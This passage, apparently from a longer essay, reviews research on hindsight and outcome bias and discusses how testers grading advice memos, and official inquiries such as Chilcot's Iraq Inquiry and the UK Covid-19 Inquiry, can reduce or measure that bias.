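Hindsight makes people settle on a single explanation of what happened, and Roese and Vohs conclude that considering other explanations can reduce the bias. Arkes, Faust, Guilmette and Hart (1988) tested a similar method on neuropsychologists, who read about a patient with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was correct and then estimated what probability they would have given it. Those who had to write down one reason for each diagnosis were less likely to show hindsight bias. The paper's title, *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*,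 overstates the result, since the exercise reduced the bias without removing it.

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) tested whether listing many reasons for a different outcome helps more than listing a few. In the second experiment, 79 students read Fischhoff's passage on the Gurkha war, and most also read that one side had won. Some of these students then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. Everyone estimated how likely the victory was, and those who knew the winner were asked to answer as they would have without knowing.

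| What the students did | Average probability of the reported victory |
|---|---|
| Read no ending | 48.3% |
| Read an ending, listed nothing | 58.2% |
| Read an ending, listed two alternatives | 54.3% |
| Read an ending, listed ten alternatives | 68.0% |

Trying to list ten alternatives roughly doubled the bias. The students found it hard and managed fewer than nine on average. Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty as a sign that there were few ways the war could have gone differently. The figure for two alternatives did not differ significantly from those in the first two rows, so the experiment doesn't show that a short list helped. With about 20 students in each group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

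A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, supports this explanation. Its participants listed either four or twelve ways in which a college football game or the 2000 presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing twelve again increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty of listing that many to their own lack of knowledge.

A tester should therefore ask graders for one or two other endings, and mention that non-specialists will struggle to think of more. It is unclear whether this advice applies to AI graders, because the explanation for it depends on people noticing how hard the task feels, and a language model can easily produce ten alternatives.

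### Fixing the odds

Another approach is to establish how likely the outcome was before knowing it can affect the judgment. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) compared several ways of doing this in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. The main story concerns Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river. She believes it won't flood this year, so she spends the money for flood barriers on the workers' kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a sudden storm floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

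The table shows how much, in values of *d*, the bad ending raised both people's estimates of the chance of a flood and their blame of her.

| Remedy | Effect on judged chance of a flood | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Estimate the chance before reading the ending | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Read both endings, then learn which one happened | Not significant | 0.48 |
| Learn that an expert put the chance at 5 per cent | 0.10, not significant | 0.38 |
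| Rate both versions side by side | Not significant | 0.49 |

Surprisingly, people who had estimated the risk a few minutes earlier still raised their estimate after reading about the deaths, almost as much as people who had given no early estimate (second row). Kneer and Skoczeń repeated the study with a story about a speeding driver. With the two stories combined, an early estimate did not significantly reduce the outcome's effect on this probability or on blame. A tester therefore can't rely on an early estimate to stop the outcome from changing a grader's later opinion. If the early estimate is the fair one, the tester should use it instead of the later one.

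Graders should record the reasons for their judgments before they learn the outcome. In a study by Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), people answered almanac-type questions, were told the right answers, and then tried to recall their original ones. Their recall was less biased when they had given a reason for the original answer. Motivation to recall correctly had no consistent effect, so paying graders to try harder may not help much.

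Giving participants the expert's probability estimate worked best. It nearly removed the outcome's effect on judged probability, although more than half of the participants still put the chance above the 5 per cent they had just read. It reduced the effect on blame by only about half. This fits Baron and Hershey's view that outcomes affect judgments by two routes, since giving people the odds blocks only the route through judged probability.

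For a real crisis, it is hard to find an expert who doesn't know the outcome. A historian who now estimates the airlift's chances as of July 1948 knows that it worked, and would be passing on hindsight with an expert's authority. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts should take care over such testimony because it is so influential. The tester could use estimates from documents of the time, such as Clay's estimate of a one-in-four chance of war, or ask people who have read a file on the crisis but don't know how it ended.

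Reading two endings is easier to arrange and suits famous cases. In that experiment, the effect on blame was 0.48 with the remedy, about half the 0.94 without it. For Berlin, the tester could write a believable page in which fog closes the airfields for most of December and the coal runs out, and have graders read it beside an equally short account of what happened. The tester should provide a single detailed alternative so that graders don't have to invent their own.

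### Hiding the ending

The surest way to keep the outcome from influencing graders is to never tell them what it was. If the tester also needs their opinion of the outcome, graders can submit a mark for the memo, with their reasons, before reading what happened. That mark should stand unless the grader can point to something in the case file that justifies changing it. This lets the tester distinguish a grader who overlooked a document from one who was swayed by the result.

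Changing the names works well for obscure crises. Few graders will know how a minor border dispute of the 1950s ended, and those who do usually won't recognize it under different names. They would probably still recognize the Berlin blockade, because very few crises involve a city deep inside hostile territory that depends on supplies by air. Leaving those facts out of the file would change the problem that the advice had to address.

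A report from Israel suggests that disguise can sometimes work even for a famous case. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) describes an exercise for intelligence cadets based on the evidence available before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel. Instructors change the evidence just enough to hide its origin. The cadets estimate the chance of an attack, and year after year they fail to predict it, although the officers who make such estimates routinely study this failure. If many cadets had recognized the war, they would presumably have got the answer right. However, the evidence is anecdotal, since Gordon heard about the exercise from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps and gives no figures.

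Testers should ask graders afterwards whether they recognized the case, and which case they thought it was. Dropping everyone who recognized it can remove the graders who know the subject best. If 30 of 40 graders recognize the case as Berlin, the ten who remain probably know the least about the Cold War and may be poor judges of whether a memo uses its evidence well.

Testers can avoid the influence of a known outcome by using a crisis that is still going on. If graders submit their marks before the crisis ends, nobody can know the outcome, including an AI adviser or AI grader. However, the case file will be thin because the secret records will stay closed for decades, and testers have to wait for crises to happen.

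### Measuring what is left

A tester who can't hide the ending can at least measure how much it influences the panel. As in experiments on outcome bias, the tester takes one memo about an obscure crisis, writes a good ending and a bad one, and randomly assigns each grader to read the good ending, the bad ending or neither. Afterwards, the tester tells everyone what really happened.

Suppose the average marks, on Baron and Hershey's scale from −3 to 3, are 1.20 with the good ending, 0.90 with no ending given and 0.50 with the bad ending. The outcome effect is 1.20 − 0.50 = 0.70 points, which matches the average effect in Baron and Hershey's first experiment. Compared with giving no ending, the good ending raises the mark by 0.30 points and the bad ending lowers it by 0.40.

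Suppose the same panel compares two advisers, and Adviser A's memo really is 0.40 points better than Adviser B's. But A's advice led to a bad outcome and B's led to a good one.

| | Mark without an ending | Ending | Mark with the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adviser A** | 1.30 | Bad | 0.90 |
| **Adviser B** | 0.90 | Good | 1.20 |

B wins by 0.30 points, and every grader may have followed the rubric in good faith.

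Using many cases helps, because luck tends to even out. On these assumptions:

measured gap = true gap + 0.70 × (A's share of good endings − B's share)

B scores higher than A only if its share of good endings is more than 0.40/0.70, or 57 percentage points, higher than A's. In ten cases each, B would need at least six more successes than A, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But if A were only 0.10 points better, B would need only two more. If each adviser's cases end well 60 per cent of the time, independently, B will have at least two more successes than A about one time in four. Outcome effects are therefore most likely to reverse the ranking when the advisers are close in quality, which is also when people most want a test to decide between them.

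Measuring the effect takes many graders. If marks vary as much as the physician ratings in Aiyer and colleagues' study, comparing two groups of 50 graders would detect a true effect of 0.70 points about four times in five. Even then, the estimate could easily be wrong by almost half a point. The tester can save effort by having each grader mark several memos, with a random ending for each. An AI grader can mark each version many times.

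Subtracting the measured effect from the panel's marks would be accurate only if the effect were the same for every memo, and Plaum and colleagues found a large effect for one emergency case and none for another. The effect also has to be measured on obscure crises, because graders will not believe a false outcome for a well-known one such as the Berlin airlift. The measurement is more useful for judging whether a panel is fit for close comparisons than for deciding how much to correct each mark.

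### Two British inquiries

Official inquiries can't use most of these remedies because their members already know the outcome, which is usually why the inquiry was set up. They can still ask whether people had identified the risks beforehand, and show the documentary evidence.

The Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, examined Britain's part in the 2003 invasion and reported in 2016. Its *Executive Summary* reports that Tony Blair, the prime minister who took Britain into the war, said that with hindsight the aftermath was the hard part, but "at the time, of course, we could not know that". The inquiry replied that he could have reached this conclusion without hindsight. Blair had argued in a 1999 speech that successful interventions require a long commitment, and ministers and officials had often told him the same about Iraq. *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016) lists four dangers that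 people had explicitly identified before the invasion: internal strife, Iran pursuing its interests, regional instability and Al Qaida activity in Iraq.

Some of the Iraq Inquiry's criticisms would stand however the war had ended. The inquiry named eleven points at which ministers should have discussed policy together on the basis of agreed advice from officials. It found that ministers mentioned Iraq at 26 Cabinet meetings but discussed the policy substantively at only five. A grader could check this from the minutes alone. The inquiry also said that better planning would not necessarily have prevented what happened in Iraq, though it could have reduced some of the risks.

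Considering how things looked at the time can also show that a leader deserves credit. One contribution to a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, points out that Blair's success in steering American policy through the United Nations was very important when judged without hindsight. That success is easy to overlook now because the invasion went ahead anyway.

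In the Tony Blair Institute's *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016), Blair disputed the finding on foresight. He accepted that some people had warned of sectarian bloodshed, but said that nobody had presented it as the main risk. The main warnings, he said, were about a humanitarian disaster, Saddam's use of chemical or biological weapons, resistance from the regime and the difficulty of reconstruction. He also argued that the coalition faced an insurgency fed by outside arms and money, rather than the internal fighting people had predicted.

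The second inquiry, into the Covid-19 pandemic, published its report on political decisions on 20 November 2025. It found that lockdowns became inevitable only because of what the United Kingdom's four governments had done and failed to do (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, the chair, Baroness Hallett, accepts that ministers worked under extreme pressure and at first without good data, and that there was often no right answer. She still calls the response "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month".

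Her criticisms get harsher as the governments had more information, as they should under a foresight standard. She calls the repetition of earlier mistakes in autumn 2020 inexcusable, because scientists had predicted a second wave from early in the pandemic and testing had improved. The inquiry could also compare four governments facing the same virus. In autumn 2020 Scotland quickly used strict local measures, and its cases did not reach the same peak as elsewhere. The nations differ in other ways, but comparing real cases usually gives better evidence than imagining what would have happened under a different decision.

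Two of Hallett's other findings are more open to the charge of hindsight. She says that locking down a week earlier, on 16 March, would have cut deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000, or 48 per cent. That figure estimates the effect of the delay, but it doesn't show that ministers should have known to act by that date. She also says the clear and compelling advice had arrived "by mid March", so a fair verdict on that week depends on the exact day it came, which a defender of the finding should be able to supply.

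She also calls the arrival of a more transmissible variant in late 2020 "entirely foreseeable". Her statement refers to predictions made at the time for the second wave, but not for this variant. Biologists would have expected new variants at some point, but not necessarily one that winter that spread fast enough to overturn the plans for Christmas.

### Finding a warning afterwards

Asking whether anyone had identified the risk is better than asking whether it now seems obvious, but governments receive so many warnings that this test is still too easy to pass. Suppose officials warn a leader of 50 separate risks, each with a 5 per cent chance of coming true. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. An inquiry would therefore be likely to find an accurate warning, however sensibly the leader had weighed them all. It would quote the two or three that came true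 and leave out the other 47 or so.

A stricter test asks whether the warning justified action at the time. If *p* is the chance that a risk comes true, *H* the harm that preparation would prevent and *C* the cost of preparing, a leader should prepare when:

*pH* > *C*

If a risk has a 5 per cent chance of coming true, a precaution is worthwhile only if it would prevent harm more than 20 times its cost. A leader was therefore right to skip a precaution that would have prevented harm ten times its cost, even if the risk came true.

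Britain's failure to plan for Iraq also looks bad on this test. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, quotes the inquiry's finding that pre-war information clearly indicated how large the task after the invasion might be. Ministers also knew that the American plans were inadequate. A proper plan would have taken very little effort compared with the damage from a failed occupation, so even a modest chance of serious violence was enough to justify one. Blair has a stronger defence about the form the violence took. If officials were warned more strongly about famine or a chemical attack, a planner with limited resources would reasonably have prepared for those first. Settling this would require a list of all the major pre-war warnings, including those that did not come true, with the importance officials gave to each.

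The Israeli exercise suggests a way to check whether a warning stood out. An inquiry can give newcomers the whole disguised file, including the false alarms, and ask which dangers worry them most. If hardly any of them pick the one that came true, the inquiry should hesitate to say that a leader ought to have picked it.

A tester can do the same for memos by having a separate panel list the most serious risks in the case file before grading starts. Advisers then lose marks for ignoring any listed risk, whether or not it happened. For Berlin, the list would surely include winter fog and Soviet interference with the aircraft. An adviser who mentioned neither should lose marks for both, although neither stopped the airlift.
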